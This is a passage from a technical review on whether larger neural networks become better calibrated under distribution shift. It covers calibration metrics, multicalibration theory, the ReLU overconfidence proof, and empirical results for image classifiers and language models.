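Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence, q. If its accuracy a is no higher than q, its ECE is q − a, so the ECE falls as accuracy rises even though the confidence never changes. The gap is the ECE under shift (q minus the shifted accuracy) minus the in-distribution ECE (q minus the original accuracy), so q cancels and the gap equals the accuracy the model lost under shift.

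Suppose a small model and a large one both give confidence 0.95 to everything. Under shift, the small model's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent, so its calibration error rises from 0.15 to 0.35, a gap of 0.20. The large model's accuracy falls from 92 to 85 percent, so its error rises from 0.03 to 0.10, a gap of 0.07. The large model's confidence is closer to its accuracy on this test, and a user would benefit from that. But its confidence stays at 0.95 when the inputs change, so a harder shift that cut its accuracy to 60 percent would raise its error to 0.35, the same as the small model's.

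*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found something close to this in eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests. In the Qwen2.5 family, ECE on school science questions fell from 0.497 for the smallest model to 0.023 for the largest, while accuracy rose from 34 to 92 percent. Shen attributes the drop in ECE to accuracy rising towards a fixed level of confidence.

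The other test, TruthfulQA, uses questions whose wrong answers match common misconceptions, and every model did worse on it. For the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy was 16 points lower than on the science questions and ECE was 0.160 higher, just as the algebra for constant confidence predicts. (This is not strictly a calibration gap, since neither test is known to match the training data.)

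### Signed drift

As in the earlier example of an underconfident model, a falling calibration error can hide a change for the worse. In another invented example, a model gives every in-distribution input a confidence of 0.80 and is right 88 percent of the time. Under shift, its confidence is 0.72 and its accuracy is 70 percent. Its calibration error falls from 0.08 to 0.02, so the calibration gap is −0.06. But confidence minus accuracy rises from −0.08 to +0.02, a drift of +0.10 towards overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports a similar pattern in recent image classifiers that start out underconfident.

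Studies should therefore report the signed drift next to the gap:

drift = (confidence − accuracy) under shift − (confidence − accuracy) in-distribution

This can be rearranged as the accuracy lost minus the confidence lost. The model in the example lost 18 points of accuracy and 8 points of confidence, so its confidence fell a little under half as much as its accuracy. That ratio was zero for both the small and the large model with constant confidence 0.95. If scale improves a model's uncertainty, and not just its answers, the ratio should rise towards one as models grow.

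*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) proposed a signed version of ECE that removes the absolute values. (Its sign convention is the reverse of the one here, so a positive value means underconfidence.) Without absolute values, the bins add up to overall accuracy minus average confidence, so the choice of bins has no effect and small test sets no longer bias the result upward.

The drawback of a signed error is that overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. A model that is 0.10 overconfident on half its inputs and 0.10 underconfident on the rest has a signed error of zero, so *Beyond Deep Ensembles* reports the signed and unsigned errors together. For two-class problems, Berta and colleagues offer an alternative that measures overconfidence and underconfidence separately. In this example, each would be 0.05, adding up to the total error of 0.10.

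### Controls for a convincing study

Larger models are usually more accurate, so a study has to compare them with smaller ones at matched accuracy. Robustness researchers faced the same problem earlier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defined effective robustness as accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, and *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) recommends always adjusting robustness comparisons for classification error. For calibration, Yang and colleagues either reweight the stronger model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy equals the weaker model's, or keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In some settings, matching accuracy reversed the ranking of large and small language models in up to 53 percent of comparisons.

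Selecting by outcome can make a calibrated model look overconfident. A model that gives every answer 0.90 confidence and is right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to 70 percent accuracy makes it look overconfident by 0.20. Where possible, it seems fairer to match accuracy by changing the inputs, for example by blurring the photographs more for the larger model until both models make the same number of mistakes.

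Size also has to vary separately from training data and post-training. Roschewitz and colleagues found that image classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, regardless of the calibration method, so an effect of pretraining could be mistaken for an effect of size. For language models, *LLMs on the Line* (2025) concludes that the pretraining data determine how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. Separating size from data is hard with publicly available models. Cao and colleagues could not do it with the four model families they used, because the training details of three are not public. A better study would train one series of models that varies only in size and another that varies only in data, and would test language models before and after post-training.

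Too little tuning can make scale look more helpful than it is. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen training settings brought a model with 4 million parameters within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1 percent for a model with 134 million. If every size gets the same brief search for good settings, the small models are likely to end up further from their best loss. It is an open question whether calibration is as sensitive to tuning as loss is, but a study can avoid the problem by searching more widely at small sizes, where each run takes less compute.

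The shifts should be ones that the models did not meet in pretraining. If a model's pretraining data included thousands of sketches, a test on sketches is hardly a shift for it, and success doesn't show how the model behaves on inputs that the data missed. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) point out in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that unseen material is getting harder to find. Developers often don't disclose what they trained on, and new tests go out of date quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the accuracy of leading models rose from below 10 percent to over 60 percent within a year of its release. Questions written after a model's training ended are the safest choice.

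The in-distribution baseline should also match each model's training data. Effective robustness originally used one in-distribution test set for all models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, another image collection. ImageNet is already a shift for the YFCC models, so a calibration gap measured from it would compare their calibration under two different shifts.

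The test should not allow recalibration on labelled examples from the shifted data, because even a few can hide the problem. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) tested a procedure that lets language models answer only when their error rate is predicted to stay under a target. When the procedure was set up on an easier dataset and applied to a harder one, two models made several times as many errors as the target allowed. Using 25 labelled prompts from the harder dataset restored control of the error rate in every case, though the models answered fewer prompts. Every method compared should also get the same indirect help. One recalibration method in Roschewitz and colleagues' study used a set of unrelated texture images, so they also tested the standard methods with those images.

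No single metric is enough to show that scaling closes the gap, because a model that gives every input the same forecast can have no calibration gap, and log loss can improve through accuracy alone. The gap should close in both ECE and signed drift, before and after temperature scaling on in-distribution data, and a proper scoring rule should show that the forecasts have not lost information.

Finally, the study needs structural baselines, meaning models with a dedicated uncertainty component, given the same training and inference compute as the plain models. Otherwise the effect of the component can't be separated from the effect of compute. The comparison should cover several model sizes, because the behaviour of these methods changes with scale. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured how the epistemic uncertainty estimated by several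 methods depends on model size. As convolutional networks grew, it rose with one method and stayed roughly flat with another, while in vision transformers it fell.

When two designs are compared by extrapolation, the winner can depend on what is assumed about their floors. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that differ in where their normalisation layers sit. The design that was behind at the tested sizes appeared to win eventually if each design could have its own floor, but it never caught up if both shared one. A claim that plain models will overtake structural ones, or the reverse, needs to hold under both assumptions.

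### What each position predicts

Under these controls, the three positions make different predictions.

| Position | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale is enough | At matched accuracy, drift shrinks as plain models grow, and any floor is below the tolerance | Drift does not shrink at matched accuracy, or every near-best fit has a floor above the tolerance |
| Structural change is needed | Plain models level off above the tolerance on unseen shifts, and an uncertainty component lowers that level at equal compute | Plain models come within the tolerance on those shifts, or the component makes no difference |
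| Training is the main cause | With size and backbone fixed, changing the loss or the post-training alters drift more than a large increase in size does | Drift is about the same whatever the loss, and the same before and after post-training |

The structural position needs evidence that plain networks fail to lower their confidence enough on unfamiliar inputs and that the added component corrects this. A high estimate of epistemic uncertainty from that component is not enough on its own. Rosso and colleagues argue from their fitted curves that even very large datasets usually leave this uncertainty too large to neglect. They may well be right, but a model can be calibrated without tracking epistemic uncertainty separately.

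The training position has to explain the drift, meaning the extra calibration error under shift, as well as the error already present in-distribution. Suppose post-training raises a model's confidence by 0.15 on every input and leaves its accuracy unchanged. A model that was calibrated in-distribution would become badly overconfident there, but the drift would stay the same because confidence rose equally on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Post-training would then explain much of the overconfidence but none of the drift.

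If the error of plain models stops falling with scale while still above the tolerance, and neither an uncertainty component nor a different training objective lowers it further, the remaining error may come from missing information, as in the pneumonia outbreak. In that case, the only remedy would be data from the new setting.

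## Why should scaling produce calibration, and where does the guarantee stop?

Neural networks usually learn by minimising log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the true probabilities, which are perfectly calibrated, minimise it. This suggests that a network with enough parameters and data will become calibrated without any component built for the purpose. Theorists have proved much of this for inputs from the training distribution. Under distribution shift, the theorems need extra conditions, and where those conditions fail, no model of any size or design is guaranteed to be calibrated.

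No real model reaches the true probabilities, though, and a model that gets as close as it can may still be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of probability against input. Half of the examples have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. An S-shaped curve cannot follow these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss predicts 75 percent at about x = 0.76, where the label is 1 only half the time. Logistic regression can also predict 50 percent everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss.

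### Local loss optimality

In that example, a simple correction to the predictions would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot express it. Błasiok and colleagues proved that, in general, a model is close to calibrated if no simple correction of its outputs would lower its loss by much, and far from calibrated if one would. Having no such correction available is called local loss optimality, and it is a much weaker condition than reaching the lowest possible loss. For example, a forecaster who always predicts the overall frequency of rain meets it, because no other constant would score better.

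To make this precise for two classes, let f(x) be the model's probability that the label y is 1. A permitted correction replaces f(x) with f(x) + η(f(x)), where η is any function that changes no faster than f(x) itself. The post-processing gap is the largest amount by which such a correction can lower the expected squared loss. The theorem relates it to the smooth calibration error (smCE), which is the largest average value of (y − f(x)) × η(f(x)) over functions η of this kind with values between −1 and 1. It is never larger than ECE and, like smooth ECE, has no sudden jumps. The two quantities satisfy

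smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smCE.

Suppose a model always predicts 0.9 and the label is 1 only 70 percent of the time. Its smooth calibration error (smCE) is 0.2, and correcting 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the squared loss by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. If no permitted correction could lower a model's squared loss by more than 0.0004, its smCE would be at most 0.02.

To prove the left-hand inequality, let β be the average of (y − f(x)) × η(f(x)) for a function η. Adding β × η(f(x)) to the predictions changes the squared loss by −2β² plus a term no larger than β², so the loss falls by at least β². Therefore, if a model has a large calibration error, a correction of this kind can always reduce its loss substantially. A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss when the correction applies to the logits.

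Błasiok and colleagues offer only heuristic arguments for why a trained network would be locally optimal. A deep network can represent a correction with a few extra layers. Suppose engineers keep adding layers as long as each one lowers the squared loss by at least 0.0001. If one well-trained layer could make any permitted correction, they would stop only once smCE was at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary training finds such corrections in a deep enough network, though they stress that this is speculative.

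The data matter at least as much as the network's size, because calibration requires local optimality on new examples, while training minimises the loss on the training set. A network that has memorised a small training set is nearly 100 percent confident on those examples and nearly always right, so it is well calibrated on them. If it is equally confident about new images but right on only 90 percent of them, it is overconfident by about 10 percentage points. Błasiok and colleagues think this is why the networks that Guo and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated. When a training set is so large that the model sees each example only once, every batch is new data, so a correction that lowers the training loss also lowers the test loss. On this account, adding parameters without adding data could make calibration worse, while adding both should improve it.

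Both sides of the inequality are averages over the same population, so calibration on one population does not guarantee calibration on another. The earlier model is 0.8 confident about every photograph and right on 90 percent of sharp ones and 60 percent of grainy ones. When two thirds of the photographs are sharp, it is calibrated, and no correction based on its confidence alone would reduce its squared loss. When only one third are sharp, lowering 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce that loss by 0.01. The theorem still holds for the new mixture, but training on the old one did nothing to reduce this avoidable loss.

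### Multicalibration

A correction that used the photograph as well as the confidence would have helped even before the shift. Raising the confidence to 0.9 for sharp photographs and lowering it to 0.6 for grainy ones reduces the squared loss by 0.02 on the original mixture and keeps the model calibrated however the mixture changes. So a network able to tell sharp photographs from grainy ones could learn to stay calibrated under this particular shift just by minimising its loss on the original data.

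Multicalibration generalises the idea. A model is multicalibrated for a class of functions C, with tolerance γ, if

|E[c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ for every c in C.

Each c takes values between −1 and 1 and picks out or weights some kind of input. If c equals 1 on grainy photographs and 0 elsewhere, the condition limits the average bias on grainy photographs multiplied by the share of inputs they make up. For the photograph model, where y is whether the answer is right, this product is one third of −0.2, or about −0.067, so the model fails the condition at a tolerance of 0.05 even though it is perfectly calibrated overall. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to protect groups of people from biased predictions.

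Multicalibration is usually achieved by correcting a model after training, which takes additional validation data, according to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026). In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu, Kalai and Nakkiran asked whether minimising the loss is enough. They proved that for almost every n, a network with n nodes that reaches the lowest squared loss possible for its size is multicalibrated, within a tolerance of √α, for every function that a smaller network with k nodes can compute. At most (k + 2)/α sizes are exceptions. With k = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.05, that is about 400,000 sizes, or 0.04 percent of the sizes up to a billion.

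The proof uses the same improvement as before. If a k-node network detects a bias β in a model, adding k + 2 nodes to the model can correct for it and lower the loss by at least β². So the best model of a given size can have that bias only if k + 2 more nodes would lower the achievable loss by at least β². The squared loss is at most 1 to begin with and cannot fall below 0, so it can drop by that much no more than 1/β² times.

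This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect scale to help under shift. If the share of exceptional sizes stays fixed, k can grow in proportion to n, so a larger network is multicalibrated for more complicated kinds of input. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a network that gets very close to the lowest loss for its size, which the paper calls highly unrealistic. It also does not apply to the algorithms people use to train networks. In 2023, the paper reported no known experiments measuring how multicalibrated large networks trained on massive datasets are.

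A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated within groups. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated people with different characteristics and compared random forests, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, with a simple linear model. The forests often predicted the outcome more accurately overall but could have larger biases within groups. This suggests that a falling loss is weak evidence of multicalibration, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the forests learned from limited data and are not neural networks.

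### When the guarantee carries over to shifted inputs

Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how common an input is in the new population (the target) divided by how common it was in the training population (the source). If the labelling rule stays the same, then

E_target[y − f(x)] = E_source[w(x) × (y − f(x))].

The left side is the model's average bias after the shift, and the right side is a weighted average over the original data. In the photograph example, sharp photographs become half as common (w = 0.5) and grainy ones twice as common (w = 2). The right side is then ⅔ × 0.5 × 0.1 − ⅓ × 2 × 0.2 = −0.10, which matches the drop in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent while confidence stays at 0.8.

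Multicalibration limits expressions of exactly the same form as the right side, with c in place of w. If w never exceeds B, and C contains w/B, the average bias on the target is at most B × γ. To control calibration at each level of confidence, and not only the average bias, C must also contain w/B multiplied by functions of the confidence. The model needs no information about the shift in advance, as long as the density ratio happens to be one of the functions for which it is already multicalibrated.

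Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, used this argument to estimate averages in new populations, for which the weaker condition without the confidence functions is enough. They trained random forests to predict 15-year mortality from one American health survey and applied them to another. Average mortality was 27.7 percent in the first survey and 17.6 percent in the second, so reusing the first average would be off by 10.1 percentage points. An ordinary random forest was off by 1.1 points, and one they corrected for multicalibration was off by 0.5. The correction reduced the error from 6.0 to 1.8 points for people aged 18 to 24, but increased it from 0.5 to 2.2 points for those over 75.

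In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues found that the error left after correction depended heavily on the class C. They simulated increasingly severe shifts in surveys about voting and corrected the random forests with two classes of functions. A class built from decision trees kept the error low when a decision tree had generated the shift, but left considerable error when a logistic formula had generated it.

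Other researchers have extended the guarantee beyond averages. *HappyMap* (2023) applies the approach to prediction and to uncertainty estimates in unseen populations. Ye and Li prove that multicalibration itself transfers from the source distribution to nearby target distributions. They also prove that how well it transfers depends on how closely the functions learned during correction can represent the density ratio.

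The derivation relies on two conditions. The first is overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. Without it, computing w would require dividing by zero. Even with overlap, a large shift weakens the guarantee. If a kind of input is 100 times more common in the target than in the source, keeping the bias on the target below 0.05 requires a tolerance of 0.0005 on the source. At that tolerance, with k = 1,000, the theorem about network size allows about 4 billion exceptional sizes, so it guarantees nothing for a network with a billion nodes, though such a network may still do well.

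The second condition is that the labelling rule stays the same. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that a version of the guarantee still holds when the rule changes, if C contains the density ratios over inputs and labels together. No predictor can meet this guarantee for every possible change, because it would have to predict 1 everywhere under a shift that made every label 1, and 0 everywhere under a shift that made every label 0.

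### Inputs that the training data never covered

When overlap fails completely, so that the training data contain nothing from some region of inputs, no learning algorithm can guarantee accurate probabilities there. Suppose the probability of label 1 throughout that region is 0.9 in one possible world and 0.1 in another, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. Any given training set is equally likely in both worlds, so a learning algorithm cannot distinguish them and makes the same prediction, q, in both. The two errors, |q − 0.9| and |q − 0.1|, add up to at least 0.8, so the error is at least 0.4 in one of the worlds.

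| Prediction q | Error if the true probability is 0.9 | Error if it is 0.1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On a test drawn entirely from that region, these errors are also the model's calibration errors. More parameters or more data from the same source won't help. Unlabelled examples from the region won't help either, because the inputs look the same in both worlds.

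The same limit applies to every architecture, including deep ensembles and networks with probability distributions over their weights, because the argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works. It therefore doesn't support the claim, sometimes made, that the failure of plain networks on unseen inputs proves the architecture has to change. A structural method may well detect that a region is unfamiliar, which is useful if the system can then decline to answer, but it cannot determine the labels there.

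A structural method adds an assumption about unseen regions, most often that labels there are hard to predict, so confidence should fall with distance from the data. This assumption can be correct on average. If a model meets many unseen regions, half with a label probability of 0.9 and half with 0.1, then predicting 0.5 in all of them is perfectly calibrated overall, despite an error of 0.4 in each. But the assumption can also be wrong. Suppose the label is 1 whenever x is positive, and the training data run from −1 to 1. At x = 100 the label is certain to be 1, so a model that predicts 0.5 is underconfident by 0.5, while a model that extends the pattern is right.

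### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

Plain networks also have an implicit assumption built into them, and in one large family it amounts to high confidence far from the training data. These are classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence in some class as close to 100 percent as one likes.

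A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line from the origin crosses only finitely many boundaries and eventually stays in one region. From there on, each class's logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, one logit's lead over the others grows without limit. With two classes and a lead of 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 73 percent at a distance of 2, 99.3 percent at 10 and 99.995 percent at 20.

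Widening the network does not remove the effect. A wider network has more regions, but still finitely many, so the outermost ones extend to infinity. Temperature scaling only moves the effect farther out. With T = 2, the network in the example reaches 99.995 percent confidence at a distance of 40 instead of 20.

In terms of the two worlds, a ReLU network far from its data behaves like the bottom row of the table, with a worst-case error of 0.9. A model that returned to 50 percent there would reduce this to 0.4, though no further. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples and fade as it grows, do return to roughly equal probabilities for all classes. They conclude that only a change of architecture can resolve the problem. (Bayesian last layers, which average over many plausible settings of a network's final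 weights, are a less drastic proposal.)

ReLU networks do become certain infinitely far from the data, but it is less clear how much this matters for ordinary inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so no image can be infinitely far from the data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how far they had to go, they multiplied random noise images until a network was 99.9 percent confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1, which takes most images outside the valid pixel range. When they cut the pixel values back to that range, the network was still more than 95 percent confident on 99.9 percent of the images. Valid images can therefore trigger something like the effect, but these were extreme noise patterns that a camera would hardly ever produce.

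The result was milder for real photographs from outside the training classes. Hein and colleagues also tried a training method that adds noise images and penalises confidence on them, including on the image near each one where the network is most confident. The table gives the average confidence of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, which classified about 91 percent of its test images correctly.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise images |
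|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 (other kinds of object) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |

With ordinary training, the networks were less confident on unfamiliar photographs, so they were not in the regime the theorem describes, but their confidence stayed far above the minimum of 0.10. Changing the training but not the architecture removed most of this excess confidence on house numbers and none of it on CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training photographs. Even the networks trained with noise became 99.9 percent confident when the inputs were large enough, as the theorem requires.

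The theorem covers only networks whose outputs are made of linear pieces. This excludes transformers, the design behind today's language models, because their attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. Their input is also a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which cannot be multiplied by ever larger numbers as the proof requires. Language models can still be overconfident about unfamiliar questions, but Hein and colleagues' proof does not show that they must be.

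### Broad pretraining makes fewer inputs unfamiliar

Those who expect scale to be enough can accept all of this and reply that regions without training data are becoming rare. A model trained only on daytime photographs has no night-time examples to learn from, but billions of images from the internet include plenty of both. Much of what used to count as a shift is then already in the training distribution, and the arguments from local optimality and multicalibration apply again to those inputs.

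Nakkiran and colleagues rely on a version of this reply when they extend local loss optimality to the meaning of a language model's answers. Because they test calibration on individual sets of questions, such as trivia or school mathematics, the model has to be locally optimal on each set, not just on the pretraining data as a whole. They assume that it is, and consider this plausible if each set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data.

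The size of that part determines how much a correction lowers the overall training loss. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.2 on one kind of question. Correcting this lowers the squared loss on those questions by 0.04. If they make up 1 percent of the training data, the overall loss falls by 0.0004. If they make up one example in a million, it falls by 0.00000004, and training may well end before the model has learned the correction. As in Young's example with the hidden bit, a larger dataset helps even when the share stays the same, unless the share is zero.

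The reply therefore amounts to conceding that the coverage of the training data protects the model. More parameters help the model use its data, but a network ten times larger trained on the same daytime photographs has no more information about night scenes. Scaling usually increases the variety of the data along with the amount, so scale and coverage are easy to confuse.

A model with broad pretraining may be no better calibrated on inputs that are still unfamiliar. Broad coverage still helps most users, because most of what they ask resembles something on the internet. But some inputs can't be covered however much data developers collect, such as events after training ended, private records and equipment that does not exist yet. Coverage also doesn't help when class frequencies or labelling rules change after training. The local-optimality argument holds only if the model has minimised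 a proper loss, and developers often continue training language models with other objectives.

Finally, a larger model might do well in regions its training data missed, because what it learned elsewhere still holds there. If it has learned to recognise dogs in photographs, paintings and cartoons, it will probably recognise them in mosaics, and high confidence would be appropriate even if it has never seen a mosaic. The two-worlds argument does not rule this out, since it concerns the worst case, which most shifts are not. But "the pattern continues" is an assumption about unseen regions, as is "uncertainty grows with distance", and no theorem establishes which is better in general. Extending the pattern gives the better forecast for the mosaic, but it may give a confident misdiagnosis for a chest X-ray of a disease that appeared after training.

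## Are larger image classifiers better calibrated under shift?

Larger image classifiers usually have lower calibration error under shift if they were pretrained on a large, general image dataset, but often have higher error if they were trained only on a single smaller dataset. Researchers have tested hundreds of networks since 2017, but accuracy, pretraining or the training recipe usually changed along with size, so it is uncertain how much of the difference is due to size.

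### Networks trained from scratch

The worry that larger networks are worse calibrated goes back to Guo and colleagues, who measured calibration only in-distribution. They trained ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-100, which has 45,000 small training images in 100 classes. They varied the number of layers while keeping 64 filters per layer, then varied the number of filters per layer in 14-layer networks. ECE grew substantially with size in both cases. They also compared a 110-layer ResNet with LeNet-5, a five-layer design from 1998.

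| Dataset | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |

Before temperature scaling, the ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 was more than three times LeNet's. Afterwards, the ResNet had the lower ECE on both datasets. Most of the ResNet's extra calibration error was therefore average overconfidence, which temperature scaling could correct with a single number as long as the test images came from the same source as the training images.

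Size was also only one of several factors they linked to poor calibration. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had become less common by 2017. When Guo and colleagues increased it, the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet improved, and kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Late in the training of another ResNet, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the log loss on the same images got worse, so the network's probabilities were getting worse as its accuracy improved.

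Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration under distribution shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to represent uncertainty. A temperature fitted to undistorted images kept ECE low under mild distortion but not strong distortion. Ensembles of ten networks deteriorated least, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

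To check whether the ensembles did better only because they had more weights, the researchers doubled the number of filters in a single network, which roughly quadruples the weights in its convolutional layers. Under medium and strong distortion, the bigger network was no more accurate and no better calibrated than the original. This early test covered only one doubling, and the bigger network had no extra training data.

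Their other experiments show how much such results can depend on the dataset. On handwritten digits, a network with a probability distribution over its weights was the least accurate method on the ordinary test but had the best Brier score under strong shift. They had difficulty getting the same method to work on ImageNet. When they randomly replaced some of the categories in a set of 37 million online advertisement records, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than leaving the confidences unchanged.

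### Pretrained families

By 2021 engineers often pretrained a classifier on a large general collection of images and then fine-tuned it by training it further on the task of interest. Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 models from 16 families, including several trained this way, on ImageNet and 78 shifted datasets. Seventy-five of the shifted datasets consist of ImageNet photographs with one of 15 corruptions at one of five severities. Of the other three, one contains new photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure, another contains artistic renditions such as cartoons and sculptures, and the third contains photographs that people selected because a 50-layer ResNet had misclassified them.

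Three model families matter most for the dispute, and all were pretrained on large labelled image collections. The vision transformers had 87 to 633 million parameters, the BiT family of ResNets had 26 to 937 million, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor a transformer's attention layers, had 60 to 590 million.

On ordinary photographs, the larger models in a family usually had slightly higher ECE. For example, one of the smaller vision transformers misclassified 19.4 percent of the images and had an ECE of 0.010, while a larger one misclassified 11.8 percent and had an ECE of 0.017. Only one family, trained on social-media images with hashtags as labels, became both more accurate and better calibrated as model size increased.

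This trend reversed in most model families when the images were corrupted. ECE rose with the severity of the corruption, but more slowly in larger models, especially after temperature scaling on ordinary photographs. In the vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, calibration worsened so slowly that Minderer and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy would probably matter more in practice.

They then varied the pretraining data of two BiT models. The table gives ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs after temperature scaling.

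| Pretraining images | BiT with 26 million parameters | BiT with 388 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The paper calls this a 300-fold increase in data, though 230-fold is closer. The extra data left the smaller model's ECE unchanged and had no consistent effect on the larger model's. In a separate test of training time, the larger model had a lower classification error when trained for longer (17.6 versus 23.2 percent) but a higher ECE (0.028 versus 0.019).

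These results cover only ordinary photographs, so they do not show whether more pretraining data helps under shift. The smallest pretraining set was ImageNet itself, so even the model with the least data had already trained on the kind of image in the test. Adding 299 million other pictures would probably not help much on that test.

People who think scale is enough can cite this paper for the reversal under corruption, while those who think design matters can cite the differences between model families. At any given accuracy, the vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, and neither a larger BiT nor one with more pretraining eliminated the difference. Minderer and colleagues suggest that the architecture is responsible, particularly what each design assumes about the spatial layout of an image.

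That conclusion is about backbones, not uncertainty components. It is also less certain because the families differ in training as well as architecture. SimCLR and BiT are both families of ResNets, but SimCLR was pretrained without labels and was worse calibrated than BiT at a given accuracy. Training might therefore also explain part of the difference in calibration between ResNets and transformers. One of the shifted datasets also puts BiT at a disadvantage, because it consists of photographs that fooled one ResNet, which are presumably harder for other ResNets than for transformers.

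The larger models' advantage under shift may come mostly from their accuracy. Across all the shifted datasets, ECE within a family increased with classification error, and for some families a power law, ECE = a × errorᵏ, fitted well. On such a curve, a larger model that misclassifies fewer blurred photographs also has a lower ECE on them. Minderer and colleagues find this encouraging because improving accuracy may also improve calibration. But the relationship doesn't show whether larger models get better at lowering their confidence when inputs become unfamiliar.

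They also found that the model families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet remained the best on the three natural shifts. Ovadia and colleagues had found that good in-distribution calibration usually did not carry over, but they mostly compared ways of adjusting one network's uncertainty. Such an adjustment can match confidence to accuracy on familiar images without changing what the network has learned. Differences between families probably reflect differences in what the networks learned, which are more likely to persist when the images change.

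### A hundred models on new styles of image

*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) looked directly for a scaling trend. The researchers took 100 publicly available models with about 3 to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned nearly all of them on four datasets. Each dataset shows the same classes in several styles or from several sources, and the researchers held back one style or source for testing. In one dataset, for example, the models learned seven classes, including dogs, from cartoons, photographs and sketches, and were then tested on works of art. Most of the models had been pretrained on versions of ImageNet. The researchers avoided models pretrained on billions of web images, because those images might have included pictures like the ones in the tests.

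Expected calibration error (ECE) on the held-out style fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among models of the same design, those pretrained on more images also tended to have lower ECE. Naganuma and colleagues conclude that larger models and larger pretraining datasets reduce overconfidence under shift.

However, larger models also lost less accuracy. The table shows some of the results for OfficeHome, a dataset with 65 kinds of object. The models were trained on clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, and tested on artistic images.

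| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on familiar styles (%) | Accuracy on art (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 89.0 | 60.5 | 28.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 90.0 | 65.4 | 24.6 |
| ViT-small | 22 | 90.2 | 63.9 | 26.3 |
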